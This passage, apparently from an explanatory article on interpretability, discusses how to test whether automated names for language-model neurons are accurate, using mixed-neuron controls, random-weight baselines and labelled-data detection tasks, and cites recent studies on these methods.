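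The test should also measure how readily the namer finds a single job where there isn't one. An experimenter could mix the strongest examples from two unrelated neurons and ask for a name in the usual way, without revealing which lists are mixtures. Suppose the namer recognises every neuron that really has one job but also reports a single job for 60 per cent of the mixtures. If it reports a single job for 90 per cent of the model's neurons, the true share would be 75 per cent, since 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.9. If it accepted 80 per cent of the mixtures, the true share would be 50 per cent. The same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights would show how many names come from the text alone.

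Finally, researchers should test a single name for a neuron against a list of two or three separate names of the same total length. If "V shape" is right, it should predict the neuron's response to new images better than "cat faces, car fronts and pool tables". Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuronScope* that descriptions which allow a neuron several meanings predict its activity better than descriptions written in one pass. That result favours mixtures over single concepts, at least for the descriptions they compared, although a description with several meanings can also fit a wider range of activity.

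Testing neurons on labelled data partly checks their names without relying on anyone's opinion of whether a name fits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and what they added to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The names were therefore good enough to find useful neurons, but this doesn't show that they describe everything those neurons do. The 90 per cent figure has not yet been tested directly. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study but has not published its results.
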